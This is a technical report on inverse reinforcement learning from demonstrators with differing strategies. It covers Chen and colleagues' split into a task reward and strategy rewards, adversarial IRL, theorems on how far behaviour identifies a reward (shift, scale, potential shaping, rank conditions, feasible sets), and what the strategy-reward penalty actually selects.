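# Separating task reward from strategy reward in inverse reinforcement learning, and testing the recovered reward up to shift and scale

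## Inferring a goal from people who pursue it differently

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a numerical description of what someone is trying to achieve, from that person's observed behaviour. IRL methods usually assume that everyone in the data has the same goal and pursues it in the same way. That assumption fails in table tennis. Every player wants to return the ball to the opponent's side, but one pushes it with hardly any turn of the paddle, another slices it for backspin, and a third brushes upward for topspin. For *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (2020), Chen, Paleja and colleagues had ten students guide a robot arm through all three strokes, so that a program could learn both the goal the strokes share and what distinguishes each one.

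If the program fits a single reward to all the recordings and most of them show topspin, the reward will probably give credit for topspin as well as for returning the ball, and a good push will score badly. Chen and colleagues measured this effect in simulation, where they knew the true reward (called the ground-truth reward) because they had written it. In a task that involved balancing a pendulum on a cart, with 20 strategies in the data, the correlation between the single reward and the true one was only 0.51, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relation. A method that separated the goal from the strategy reached 0.998. For a simulated hopping robot with two strategies, the gap was much smaller, 0.89 against 0.943, so the harm varies considerably between tasks.

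Fitting a separate reward to each stroke avoids the mixing, but each reward then combines the goal with the manner of pursuing it and doesn't identify the part that all players share. Each fit also uses only a fraction of the data. On the pendulum task, the separate rewards had an average correlation of 0.635 with the true strategic preferences, against 0.779 for the method that separates goal from manner. Some of that gap comes from how the comparison was made, because Chen and colleagues compared the separately fitted rewards, which also contain the goal, with the preferences alone.

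### Rewards, returns and policies

IRL uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. A *state* is everything relevant about the situation at one moment, which here means the position of the ball and the angles of the arm's joints. An *action* is what the player or robot does next, and it leads, possibly with some randomness, to a new state. The *reward* is a number attached to each state, or to each state and action together. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish, and its *return* is the sum of the rewards along it. Researchers often discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

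Reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and searches by trial and error for a policy with the highest expected return. The reward is easy to specify for chess, where a win earns 1, a loss -1 and a draw 0 (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Nobody has a comparable formula for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward that would account for the behaviour of a *demonstrator* (the person or program under observation). The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

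Imitation learning, in which a program copies the demonstrator's policy, works well as long as circumstances stay the same. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) trained programs in a small maze where the path to the goal went around the left side of a wall, then moved the wall so that the path went around the right. The copied policy kept taking the old path, which was now blocked. A new policy, trained in the altered maze on a recovered reward, reached the goal reliably only when Fu and colleagues had forced the reward to depend on the state alone. Rewards that could also depend on the action led the program back to the blocked path. A recovered reward can include the demonstrator's habits, so it is more useful than a copied policy only if it describes the goal.

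### The maximum-entropy model

Working backwards from behaviour requires some model of how a reward produces behaviour. A model in which people always choose the best action fails at the first mistake. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a more forgiving one, in which the probability of a trajectory grows with the exponential of its return:

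P(trajectory) = exp(return) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(return) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two trajectories with equal returns are equally likely. One extra unit of return makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely, and three extra units about 20 times. Many versions divide the return by a *temperature*. The demonstrator acts almost at random when the temperature is high and almost perfectly when it is low. Where chance affects what happens next, the formula also multiplies in the probabilities of those chance events. The name comes from information theory. Of all the distributions that match the demonstrations on certain averages, this one has the greatest entropy, meaning it adds no preferences beyond what the averages require.

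Ziebart and colleagues wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features of a route, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns, and chose the weights that made the observed routes most probable. At the best fit, the model's expected count of each feature equals the demonstrators' average count, which matters when the demonstrators differ. They fitted one "collective utility function" to more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. The model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route.

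An average can still misdescribe everyone it includes. Suppose three routes home are alike except that they include 0, 5 and 10 miles of motorway. Three drivers always choose the 10-mile route, and a fourth always avoids the motorway. The average is 7.5 miles, and the only weight that reproduces it is a reward of about 0.17 per motorway mile. The fitted model then gives the three routes probabilities of roughly 12%, 27% and 62%, although no driver ever took the middle one. Worse, motorway driving now looks like part of what all four drivers want, although only three of them prefer it.

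Copying policies leads to the same problem. In *Robot Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration*, Chen (2020) describes a robot crossing a grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, where going right and then down is as good as going down and then right. A program that treats all demonstrations as the work of one expert may learn the mean of the two policies, which can be far from either, or it may learn one route and ignore the other. Chen attributes the single reward's poor performance on the pendulum task to this second tendency. He also cites earlier research on commercial airline pilots, who flew the same flight plan so differently that the researchers found it more practical to learn from one flight and discard the rest.

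### Adversarial IRL

Computing Z means summing over every possible trajectory, which is hopeless for a robot arm whose joints can take any angle. Adversarial IRL (AIRL), the method of Fu and colleagues, gets round this by training a classifier and a policy against each other. The classifier D estimates the probability that a given action a in a given state s came from a demonstrator rather than from the program's own policy:

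D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

Here f is a learned score, usually the output of a neural network, that serves as the reward. π(a|s) is the probability that the program's current policy takes action a in state s, which the program can look up. If exp(f) is 0.4 for some action and the policy takes that action with probability 0.1, then D = 0.8, and the classifier rates the action as more likely to come from a demonstrator than from the policy. If the policy's probability rises to 0.4, D falls to 0.5, and the classifier rates the two sources as equally likely.

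Training goes round in a loop:

1. The program runs its current policy and records the trajectories.
2. It adjusts f so that D moves towards 1 on the demonstrations and towards 0 on its own trajectories. The loss is the average of -log D on the former plus the average of -log(1 - D) on the latter.
3. It improves the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with log D - log(1 - D) as the reward, and returns to the first step.

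Substituting the formula for D into that last expression reduces it to f - log π. Training therefore favors actions with a high score f, while the term -log π adds a bonus for actions the policy rarely takes, which keeps it somewhat random. The maximum-entropy model assumes that the demonstrator makes the same trade-off. If training succeeds completely, the policy matches the demonstrator's and D equals 1/2 everywhere. An ordinary classifier would then be useless as a reward, because its output would be the same for every action. AIRL keeps f separate from π, so f can still be recovered.

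f then measures the advantage of each action, which is how much better the action is than the demonstrator's overall prospects in that state. The advantage still depends on the surroundings in which the demonstrator acted, so Fu and colleagues added a correction term to f and proved that, under certain conditions, this recovers the true reward up to a constant. There is no such correction for differences between people. The classifier uses whatever distinguishes the demonstrations from the program's own attempts. If the demonstrations are mostly topspin shots, the spin distinguishes them just as well as the successful return does.

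### Task reward and strategy reward

IRL thus faces two difficulties at once. One is ambiguity: many different rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere is the extreme case, since it makes any behaviour whatever optimal. The other is that demonstrators differ. Chen and colleagues saw that the differences could help with the ambiguity, because whatever is common to players with quite different strokes is more likely to be the goal. To exploit this they modelled each demonstrator's reward as a sum:

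R_i = R0 + a_i S_i

R0 is the *task reward*, which all demonstrators share. S_i is the *strategy-only reward* for strategy i, and the weight a_i sets how much the strategy counts. A demonstrator with strategy i is assumed to maximise the *combined reward*, R_i = R0 + a_i S_i. In table tennis, R0 would be high when the ball lands on the far side of the table, and the strategy-only reward for topspin would be high when the paddle sweeps upward. The model also assumes that every demonstrator puts the task before the strategy, so every demonstration is close to optimal under R0.

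Chen and colleagues defend a plain sum by noting that engineers already build rewards this way. The standard reward for the simulated hopper, for instance, is its forward speed plus a bonus for staying alive, minus a penalty for its actions. This shows that a sum is convenient, but not that people's motives combine by addition. And since S_i may be any function of state and action, the equation alone does not determine which part of the reward belongs to the goal and which to the strategy.

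### Clustering the demonstrators first

According to Chen and colleagues, most earlier work assumed that all demonstrators were alike. A few researchers sorted the demonstrations into groups and fitted a reward to each group. In *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014) recorded 18 people who each showed a robot three times how they wanted it to drill screws that a human had placed. Their program grouped the 54 sequences by which action tended to follow which, and chose the number of groups with a statistical criterion that penalises extra groups. It found two types of people. The "safe" type wanted the robot to wait until all the screws were in place, and the "efficient" type wanted each screw drilled as soon as it was placed. The groups agreed with an expert's labels 96.5% of the time, partly because the two types differed so clearly.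 The researchers then used IRL to learn one reward for each type.

Other methods cluster by the inferred reward itself. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, used expectation maximisation, which alternates between guessing which group each trajectory belongs to and refitting each group's reward. *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (2017) lets new groups form during fitting, so the number of groups need not be fixed in advance. These alternating procedures can get stuck on a poor grouping, and Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, found that roughly clustering the demonstrations beforehand helps prevent this. According to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), most of these methods also need a small, discrete set of states and do not extend to large continuous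 ones, such as the positions of a robot arm.

A more basic shortcoming of using clustering to find a common goal is that the fitted rewards have no stated relation to each other. This shortcoming prompted Chen and colleagues to split the reward. Both of Nikolaidis's types wanted the screws drilled, but the method had to learn this separately for each type, from that type's share of 54 sequences, and nothing in the result identifies it as their shared goal.

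### Comparison up to shift and scale

Whichever method produces it, a recovered reward needs to be checked against the true one. The raw numbers will not match even when the method has worked perfectly, because a reward has no natural zero or unit. The same is true of everyday temperature scales. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, which changes the numbers but not which of two days is hotter, or whether one rise in temperature is twice as large as another.

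The maximum-entropy formula shows why. Adding 1 to every reward in a task that always lasts 1,000 steps raises every undiscounted return by 1,000. The factor exp(1000) then appears in both the numerator and Z and cancels, so the demonstrator's behaviour does not change. This requires trajectories of equal length. If a demonstrator can end the task early, adding a positive constant rewards taking longer. The condition holds in the pendulum and hopper simulations, where Chen and colleagues removed the rules for early termination and stopped every run at 1,000 steps.

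Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but it makes a maximum-entropy demonstrator more consistent, exactly as halving the temperature would. An observer who does not know the temperature therefore cannot separate how strong a demonstrator's preference is from how carefully the demonstrator pursues it. AIRL in effect sets the temperature to 1, which fixes the reward's scale by convention. The figures of 0.51 and 0.998 are correlations, which do not change when one adds a constant to either reward or multiplies it by a positive number.

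## What behaviour can reveal about a reward: the proofs

No amount of observation can distinguish two rewards that lead to the same behaviour. Correlation is unaffected by two harmless differences, a shift and a change of scale. Other differences also leave behaviour unchanged, and some of them can make a recovered reward look like the opposite of the true one.

### Shift and scale

Take a task in which every trajectory lasts T steps, and add a constant c to every reward. The return of every trajectory then rises by

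c(1 + γ + γ² + ... + γ^(T-1))

In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 - γ) to every return, whatever the demonstrator does. With γ = 0.9, for example, an extra 1 per step adds 10 to every return. The differences between policies' returns therefore stay the same. Multiplying every reward by a positive number k multiplies every return by k, which keeps the returns in the same order. A negative k would reverse the order and make the worst policy the best.

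The argument about shifts fails if the demonstrator can end the task early. Suppose a demonstrator can walk five steps to a goal worth 1, or quit after one step with a reward of 0, and there is no discounting. Walking is better, with a return of 1 rather than 0. If we subtract 0.5 from the reward for every step, walking returns 1 - 2.5 = -1.5 and quitting returns -0.5, so quitting is better.

Behaviour does reveal the scale of a reward when the demonstrator is maximum-entropy with a known, fixed temperature. At temperature 1, such a demonstrator choosing between rewards of 1 and 0 takes the better one with probability 0.73. If both rewards double, the probability rises to 0.88. An observer who knows the temperature is 1 can therefore recover the difference between the rewards by taking the natural logarithm of the odds, which is 1 for odds of 0.73 to 0.27. The observer needs the temperature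 because rewards of 2 and 0 at temperature 2 also give a probability of 0.73.

### Potential shaping

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell introduced a much larger family of harmless changes, known as potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its *potential*, and replace the reward for moving from state s to state s' with

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') - Φ(s)

In effect, the demonstrator receives the potential of each state on arrival and pays it back on leaving. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the proof that this never changes which policy is best. Over n steps, the added terms come to

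[γΦ(s1) - Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) - Φ(s1)] + γ²[γΦ(s3) - Φ(s2)] + ...

Here γΦ(s1) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, as does γ²Φ(s2), and so on. These terms cancel, so the telescoping sum reduces to γ^n Φ(sn) - Φ(s0). If the task goes on forever, γ^n tends to 0, and so does the first term. If the task ends, the first term is 0 because the definition of shaping requires the final state to have potential 0. In both cases, the new return is the old return minus Φ(s0). The demonstrator can't influence the starting state, so every policy's return falls by the same amount.

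A corridor with three positions shows how strange a shaped reward can look. The true reward is 1 for stepping from the middle to the goal and 0 for anything else, with γ = 0.9. Let Φ be 2 at the start, 5 in the middle and 0 at the goal. The step from the start to the middle then earns a shaped reward of 0.9 × 5 - 2 = 2.5, and the step from the middle to the goal earns 1 - 5 = -4. From these two numbers, a reader would conclude that the demonstrator wants to be in the middle and wants to avoid the goal. But each step spent waiting in the middle earns 0.9 × 5 - 5 = -0.5, and the totals are as follows.

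| Behaviour | True return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 0.9 | -1.1 |
| Wait one step in the middle, then go on | 0.81 | -1.19 |
| Stay in the middle for ever | 0 | -2 |

Every shaped return is 2 lower than the true return, so the ranking is the same. But on the two steps that lead to the goal, the true and shaped rewards have a correlation of -1. This is why some researchers measure the distance between rewards in ways that ignore shaping.

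In a task without an end, a shift is shaping with the same potential in every state. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of -10 everywhere, each step gains 0.9 × (-10) + 10 = 1. When a task can stop early, a shift can change which behaviour is best, because shaping requires the final state to have potential 0. Subtracting 0.5 per step corresponds to a potential of 5 in every other state, so the last step must lose 5 instead of 0.5. This 5 is the discounted sum of losing 0.5 per step for ever. With the larger final penalty, walking to the goal and quitting both lose exactly 5 in total, so walking remains better. Plain subtraction leaves out the final penalty, so the demonstrator can avoid future penalties by quitting.

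Shaping also doesn't change how a maximum-entropy demonstrator behaves. It lowers the value of every action available in state s by the same Φ(s), so the change cancels from the choice probabilities, as a shift does. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the temperature is known, such a demonstrator's policy determines the reward up to shaping and one other kind of change.

### Rewards that depend on chance outcomes

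The other change arises when a reward depends on an action's outcome. Suppose a stroke lands the ball on the table 80% of the time. A reward of 1 for landing and 0 for missing averages 0.8 per stroke, and so does a reward of 0.5 for landing and 2 for missing. A demonstrator who maximises expected return behaves identically under both, although the second rewards a miss four times as much as a landing.

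The two rewards no longer have the same average once the odds change. If a better paddle raises the success rate to 95%, the average under the first reward rises to 0.95 and the average under the second falls to 0.575. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result for programs that learn a reward of this kind in one environment and use it in another. Wherever the chances differ between the two environments, a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly can have any average value in the second. Making the reward depend only on the state and action removes this freedom, but still allows shaping. Most of the theorems below use this restriction.

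How much this matters depends on how the reward will be used. Any reward that ranks the right policy first is enough to find a good policy for the environment where the demonstrations took place, but it may not be enough to find out what the demonstrator wants or to train a program for different conditions.

### What a perfect demonstrator reveals

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised every reward for which a given policy is optimal. They assumed that the reward depends only on the state, so all actions available in a state bring the same immediate reward. The observed action is therefore optimal if the states it leads to are worth at least as much, on average, as those any other action leads to. This gives one inequality for each state and each alternative action. The all-zero reward satisfies these inequalities for any policy, because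 both sides are always zero.

Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing the solution that most clearly separates the observed policy from its alternatives. This is a sensible way to pick one reward, but it is not evidence that the demonstrator has that reward.

Excluding the zero reward does not help much. Another reward function gives 1 for the demonstrator's action in each state and 0 for every other action. The demonstrator then receives the maximum reward at every step, so the policy is optimal. The reward for the demonstrator's action must be the same in every state, because a larger reward in one state could make it worth acting differently elsewhere to reach it. A perfect demonstrator's behaviour shows which action is best, but not by how much.

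Mistakes reveal more about the reward, provided they follow a known pattern. With a constant reward, a maximum-entropy demonstrator who always has the same number of actions available would choose uniformly at random, so a constant reward is ruled out if the demonstrator consistently favours some actions. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes this point against the common view that IRL can never identify a reward because a constant reward explains any behaviour.

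### One maximum-entropy demonstrator

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what a single maximum-entropy demonstrator leaves open. Their result uses the *value* v(s) of a state, the total that the demonstrator can expect to collect from s onwards, including the bonus for acting randomly. At temperature λ, the probability of an action depends on how the action's immediate reward plus discounted future value compares with the value of the current state:

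λ log π(a|s) = R(s, a) + γE[v(s')] - v(s)

E[v(s')] is the average value of the next state. Rearranged, the equation gives the reward:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) - γE[v(s')]

With enough data, an observer can estimate the policy π and the chances of moving between states, but not v. Cao and colleagues proved that putting any function v into the formula gives a reward for which π is the demonstrator's policy and v is its value. This is possible because the reward has more unknowns than the policy has independent probabilities. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 rewards to find but only 30 independent probabilities, since the four in each state add up to 1. The remaining 10 unknowns are the values of the 10 states, and changing them amounts to shaping the reward.

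We can always set v to 0 everywhere, which gives R = λ log π. At temperature 1, an action that the demonstrator takes 73% of the time then gets a reward of -0.31, and one taken 27% of the time gets -1.31. This reward reproduces the behaviour perfectly, but it only encodes how often the demonstrator takes each action. In the maze where Fu and colleagues moved the wall, it would still favour the old moves.

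### Two demonstrators who share a reward

A demonstrator's choice depends on both an action's immediate reward and the rewards it makes possible later, and Cao and colleagues saw that a second demonstrator can help to separate the two. Suppose option A gives a reward of x immediately and ends the task, while option B gives y immediately and z one step later, then ends the task. At temperature 1, the log odds of choosing B are y + γz - x. If a demonstrator with γ = 0.5 picks B half the time, the log odds are 0. This could be because B's immediate reward is 1 lower than A's and its later reward is 2, or because x and y are equal and z is 0.

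A second demonstrator with the same rewards but γ = 0.9 picks B 69% of the time, which makes the quantity 0.8. Subtracting the two equations gives 0.4z = 0.8, so z is 2, and B does give 1 less reward now. A change in the dynamics works the same way, for instance if the later reward arrives half the time in one environment and 90% of the time in another.

The general theorem covers two maximum-entropy demonstrators who share a reward but differ in their discounting or in the dynamics of their environments. If they differ enough, only one reward fits both policies, up to an added constant. Cao and colleagues call such a pair of environments *value-distinguishing*. Each combination of state and action gives one equation, and the unknowns are the values of each state for each demonstrator, so 10 states and 4 actions give 40 equations in 20 unknowns. The constant can't be determined because the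 tasks never end, so adding it to the reward changes neither policy.

Cao and colleagues compare their result with an earlier one by Amin and Singh, which recovers a state-only reward up to shift and scale by observing a demonstrator in several suitably chosen environments. The scale cannot be determined in that setting because the demonstrator's choices contain no randomness from which to infer how strong its preferences are.

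A deadline can sometimes replace a second demonstrator. As it approaches, the future counts for less, so changes in one demonstrator's behaviour separate present from future rewards much as two discount factors do. Cao and colleagues prove that this can determine a reward up to a constant if the reward does not change over time, the observer knows the reward at the end, and the actions vary enough in their effects. Every state must also be reachable after the same number of steps. A robot that has to move one square at every step on a chequered board does not meet this last condition, because the colour of its square depends only on the starting colour and the number of moves. With γ = 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward of every white square and subtracting 1 from every black one would change the total discounted reward of all paths from the same starting square equally.

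### A condition that researchers can check

Value-distinguishing is hard to verify from its definition. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with an equivalent condition that a computer can test. For each action a, let T1_a and T2_a be the tables of probabilities for moving from each state to each other state in the two environments. Put the matrices I - γ1 T1_a and I - γ2 T2_a side by side, where I is the identity matrix, and stack the resulting blocks for all actions. The two demonstrators determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

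rank of the stacked matrix = 2|S| - 1

where |S| is the number of states. Each row of the matrix represents one equation, for one state and one action. The rank is the number of equations that do not merely repeat or combine others, and there are 2|S| unknown values, one per state for each demonstrator. So the condition requires the two environments to supply enough independent equations to fix everything except the shift.

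Rolland and colleagues tested this on 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states, and the rank was 35 every time, the number required. On a grid of 100 squares, where the robot's moves went astray at random, raising the randomness from 0.2 to 0.4 was enough to identify the reward even with the same discount factor. Changing only the discount factor was also enough, but this works only if the actions differ sufficiently in where they lead. If they do, an observer can also identify a reward from a single demonstrator, provided the reward is known to depend on the state alone. This helps explain why Fu and colleagues could transfer state-only rewards to the altered maze.

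Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators can identify the reward in an environment with an *exogenous* variable, one that changes regardless of what the demonstrator does, such as the weather. For example, a bonus of 5 whenever the wind blows from the north adds the same amount to every policy's expected return, so no choice can reveal it. When they added wind to the grid, pushing the robot one extra step, the reward stayed unidentified however many demonstrators they used. But after four demonstrators in different wind conditions, further ones added no information, and a policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal under a new pattern of wind. A wrong reward can therefore transfer, as long as its errors don't affect the choices in the new environment. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank condition for this, which holds when a demonstrator in the new environment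 would add no further information about the reward.

Prior knowledge about the reward can also make it identifiable. In a model of a firm deciding how much to invest, with 400 possible states and an exogenous productivity level, the rank was 552, but identification needed 799. Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities: output, remaining capital and investment. With this assumption, they could identify the reward exactly, with the correct weights of 1, 1 and -1. Even the shift was determined, because no weighted sum of these three quantities is constant.

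### How far the theorems reach

The theorems assume that the observer knows the demonstrators' policies, temperatures and discount factors, and how the environments work. Finite data give only estimates, and a tiny error in a matrix can change its rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore provide a safety margin, which grows with the error in the estimated probabilities and the number of actions. Cao and colleagues warn that two environments may differ enough in principle but so little in practice that small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward.

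Human behaviour poses a harder problem. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most IRL methods assume exponential discounting, whereas behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, so that a reward's value falls steeply over the first delay and more gently afterwards. This matters for the method with two discount factors, which uses the assumed discounting to separate present rewards from future ones. Rolland and colleagues show that their results also hold for certain other forms of randomness, but the observer still has to know which form applies. Learning the demonstrator's way of choosing along with the reward does not easily solve the problem, because a learner that prefers the simplest joint explanation always has degenerate solutions available, as Armstrong and Mindermann prove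 in work cited by Skalse and Abate.

The 27% of choices that look like errors may be good decisions. According to Rawat and Rust, economists who infer preferences from choices use the same formula for choice probabilities, but they assume that the person chooses optimally and responds to circumstances the observer cannot see. We cannot tell from the formula alone which interpretation is right.

### Different rewards in one environment

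The recovery theorems for two demonstrators do not apply to the table-tennis players, who act under the same conditions and have different combined rewards. Cao and colleagues, and Rolland and colleagues, prove these theorems for demonstrators who share one reward and act under different conditions.

Under the rank condition, a second demonstrator helps identify the reward only if the dynamics or discount factors differ. If both are the same, the right half of the stacked matrix repeats the left half, and the rank is only |S|. On the 100-square grid, the rank is then 100, but identification needs 199. Observing two players with identical rewards would then reveal no more than observing one, and players with different rewards have no common unknown to solve for. Each combined reward can still be shaped by its own potential, and dividing it into task and strategy adds a further ambiguity. Recording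 every stroke under two sufficiently different conditions, say with two paddles of different weight, could in principle fix each combined reward up to a constant, but it would not determine the division into task and strategy.

### Sets of feasible rewards

Other work describes the *feasible set*, all the rewards that the data do not rule out, instead of looking for a single reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) extended this to several imperfect demonstrators. Each demonstrator has a declared limit ε on how far their return falls short of the best possible return. A reward is feasible for a demonstrator if their shortfall under that reward is within the limit, and the joint set contains the rewards that are feasible for every demonstrator. The method requires only these limits, not a formula for how people make mistakes.

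This setup is closer to the splitting problem than those of the other theorems. If every player is close to optimal under the task reward R0, as Chen and colleagues assume, then R0 should lie in the joint feasible set, with ε as the most return that a player gives up for style. Suppose each player is within 0.05 of the best return. If a reward gives topspin play a return of 0.9 and pushing 0.5, the player who pushes falls 0.4 short, so that reward is excluded. A reward under which both earn 0.9 remains feasible. A player who ignores topspin is therefore evidence against a shared reward for topspin.

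Adding a demonstrator either shrinks the joint set or leaves it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that it shrinks if the new demonstrator has a small enough limit and spends enough time on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator tried. If the earlier demonstrators covered 50 pairs and the new one spends 20% of the time on other pairs, the limit must be below 0.2/50 = 0.004. This limit is less strict than it looks, because Kim and colleagues scale the rewards to add up to 1 over all pairs, which makes a typical reward tiny.

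In earlier work, which Kim and colleagues credit to Poiani and others, imperfect demonstrators also narrowed the feasible set, but only alongside an optimal one. Kim and colleagues try to do without the optimal demonstrator, and they give two guarantees. Under the first, the set is nearly right if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small declared limit. The second is supposed to need only demonstrators who together cover enough of the environment, but it requires that, for every badly wrong reward, some demonstrator is already close to their limit under an acceptable reward, and that moving to the wrong reward increases the optimal policy's lead over that demonstrator.

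This second condition looks very hard to meet. A wrong reward could be positive for a single action that the optimal policy never takes, and zero otherwise. The optimal policy would then receive zero reward, so it could not be ahead of any other policy. Under an acceptable reward it is never behind, so its lead cannot be larger under the wrong reward. As stated, the theorem therefore cannot guarantee an error smaller than the one such a reward produces, and the case for recovery without any near-optimal demonstrator is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

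Even perfect recovery in this sense means finding all the rewards under which the optimal policy remains optimal. A constant reward is among them, because every policy is optimal when all outcomes have the same reward. In the table-tennis example, a reward that gives 0.7 to every shot, including those into the net, is consistent with anything the players do. Kim and colleagues therefore impose extra requirements to choose a useful reward from the set. They take one of these from Lazzati and Metelli, who choose a reward at the centre of the set to represent the rest.

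## Why splitting a reward needs further assumptions

Suppose an observer knew the exact combined reward of every table-tennis player, with no doubt left about shaping, shift or scale. The observer still could not tell which part of those rewards was the goal. Take any function g of states and actions, add it to the task reward, and subtract g/a_i from each strategy-only reward. Then

(R0 + g) + a_i(S_i - g/a_i) = R0 + a_i S_i = R_i

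Every combined reward is the same as before, so every demonstrator behaves as before.

The new task reward can be any function because g can be any function. With g = -R0, the task reward becomes zero, and each strategy-only reward now includes the reward for landing the ball. With g = -2R0, the task reward becomes -R0, which has a correlation of -1 with the true task reward, and each strategy-only reward gains 2R0/a_i to compensate. Both versions fit the demonstrations perfectly.

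Recording more strokes does not determine how to split the reward. For each state and action, three strategies give three combined rewards, but the task reward and the three strategy-only rewards make four unknowns. With 20 strategies, there are 20 combined rewards and 21 unknowns. The data do not determine the weights either, since doubling a_i and halving S_i leaves the combined reward unchanged. Any method that returns a single split must therefore rely on assumptions that do not come from the demonstrations.

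### What a penalty on the strategy rewards selects

Chen and colleagues prefer splits in which the strategy-only rewards are small. For each strategy, they add a penalty to the AIRL loss equal to a_i times the average absolute value of S_i over the states and actions that the strategy's policy visits. They call this L2 regularisation, which usually implies squaring, but their formula uses the norm without squaring it, and the norm of a single number is its absolute value.

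They do not work out which task reward the penalty selects. The derivation below is this report's own. It holds the combined rewards fixed, lets R0 and S_i take any value in any state, and assumes that all strategies visit the same states and actions equally often.

Since S_i = (R_i - R0)/a_i, the total penalty for one state and action is

Σ a_i |S_i| = Σ |R_i - R0|

Raising R0 slightly takes it further from every combined reward below it and closer to every one above it. The total therefore stops falling when as many combined rewards lie above R0 as below it, which makes R0 their median. A squared penalty with the same weights is

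Σ a_i S_i² = Σ (R_i - R0)² / a_i

and setting its derivative to zero gives a weighted mean:

R0 = Σ (R_i / a_i) / Σ (1 / a_i)

Suppose three strategies have combined rewards of 1, 2 and 9 for the same action in the same state, and all the weights are 1.

| Task reward | Sum of absolute differences | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the median) | 1 + 0 + 7 = 8 | 1 + 0 + 49 = 50 |
| 4 (the mean) | 3 + 2 + 5 = 10 | 9 + 4 + 25 = 38 |

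The absolute-value penalty selects the median, 2, and the squared penalty selects the mean, 4. Nobody can tell from the demonstrations which is right, because both splits add up to the same total rewards of 1, 2 and 9. If the third reward were 900, the median would still be 2, but the mean would rise to 301.

Increasing a strategy's weight a_i also doesn't strengthen its regularisation. Chen and colleagues suggest that it does, because the strategy then has more influence on the combined reward. But a_i cancels out of the absolute-value penalty, so if a_i doubles, S_i can halve without changing the penalty or the task reward. With a squared penalty, a larger weight reduces the penalty on a strategy for differing from the task reward. In the example above, giving the third strategy a weight of 4 moves the weighted mean from 4 to 2.33, further from that strategy's reward of 9.

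With only two strategies, the absolute-value penalty often fails to select a single task reward. If the combined rewards are 3 and 7, every task reward between 3 and 7 has the same total penalty of 4. The simulated hopper had two strategies, hopping and crawling, so wherever their combined rewards differed, something other than this penalty must have determined where the task reward fell between them.

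### Habits that everyone shares

Suppose every player takes a short backswing, and each combined reward includes 0.3 for doing so. The median and the mean both include the 0.3, so the task reward does too. This is correct if "task reward" means whatever the demonstrators share, but it becomes a problem when someone uses the result to describe the goal. A program that learned from drivers in France would treat keeping to the right as part of the task of getting home, however much the drivers differed in speed or route, so it would drive dangerously in Britain.

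With the absolute-value penalty, a habit can enter the task reward without being common to every strategy. Suppose the combined rewards for push, slice and topspin assign 0, 0 and 1 to an upward sweep of the paddle. The task reward for the sweep is the median, 0. If someone labels three varieties of topspin as separate strategies, the values become 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the median rises to 1. The strategy-only rewards for push and slice must then be -1 to cancel it. With a squared penalty, the task reward is the mean, which rises less, from 0.33 to 0.6.

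The split between task reward and strategy reward depends on how finely someone divides the strokes into strategies, which the combined rewards do not determine. The number of recordings of each stroke does not affect the split, because each strategy counts once in the penalty.

### States that only one strategy visits

When strategies visit a state at different rates, each one counts in proportion to its visits. If the strategy with a combined reward of 9 makes 60% of the visits, the weighted median is 9 instead of 2. If no other strategy visits the state, both kinds of penalty set R0 to 9 and that strategy's own reward to 0, because this makes the penalty zero.

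For example, only topspin players may have the paddle low and rising steeply just before contact. The penalty moves the whole reward for that position into the task reward, so topspin is rewarded as part of the goal, which is the error that splitting was meant to prevent. The strategy-only reward for topspin is then zero in the states where the stroke is most distinctive.

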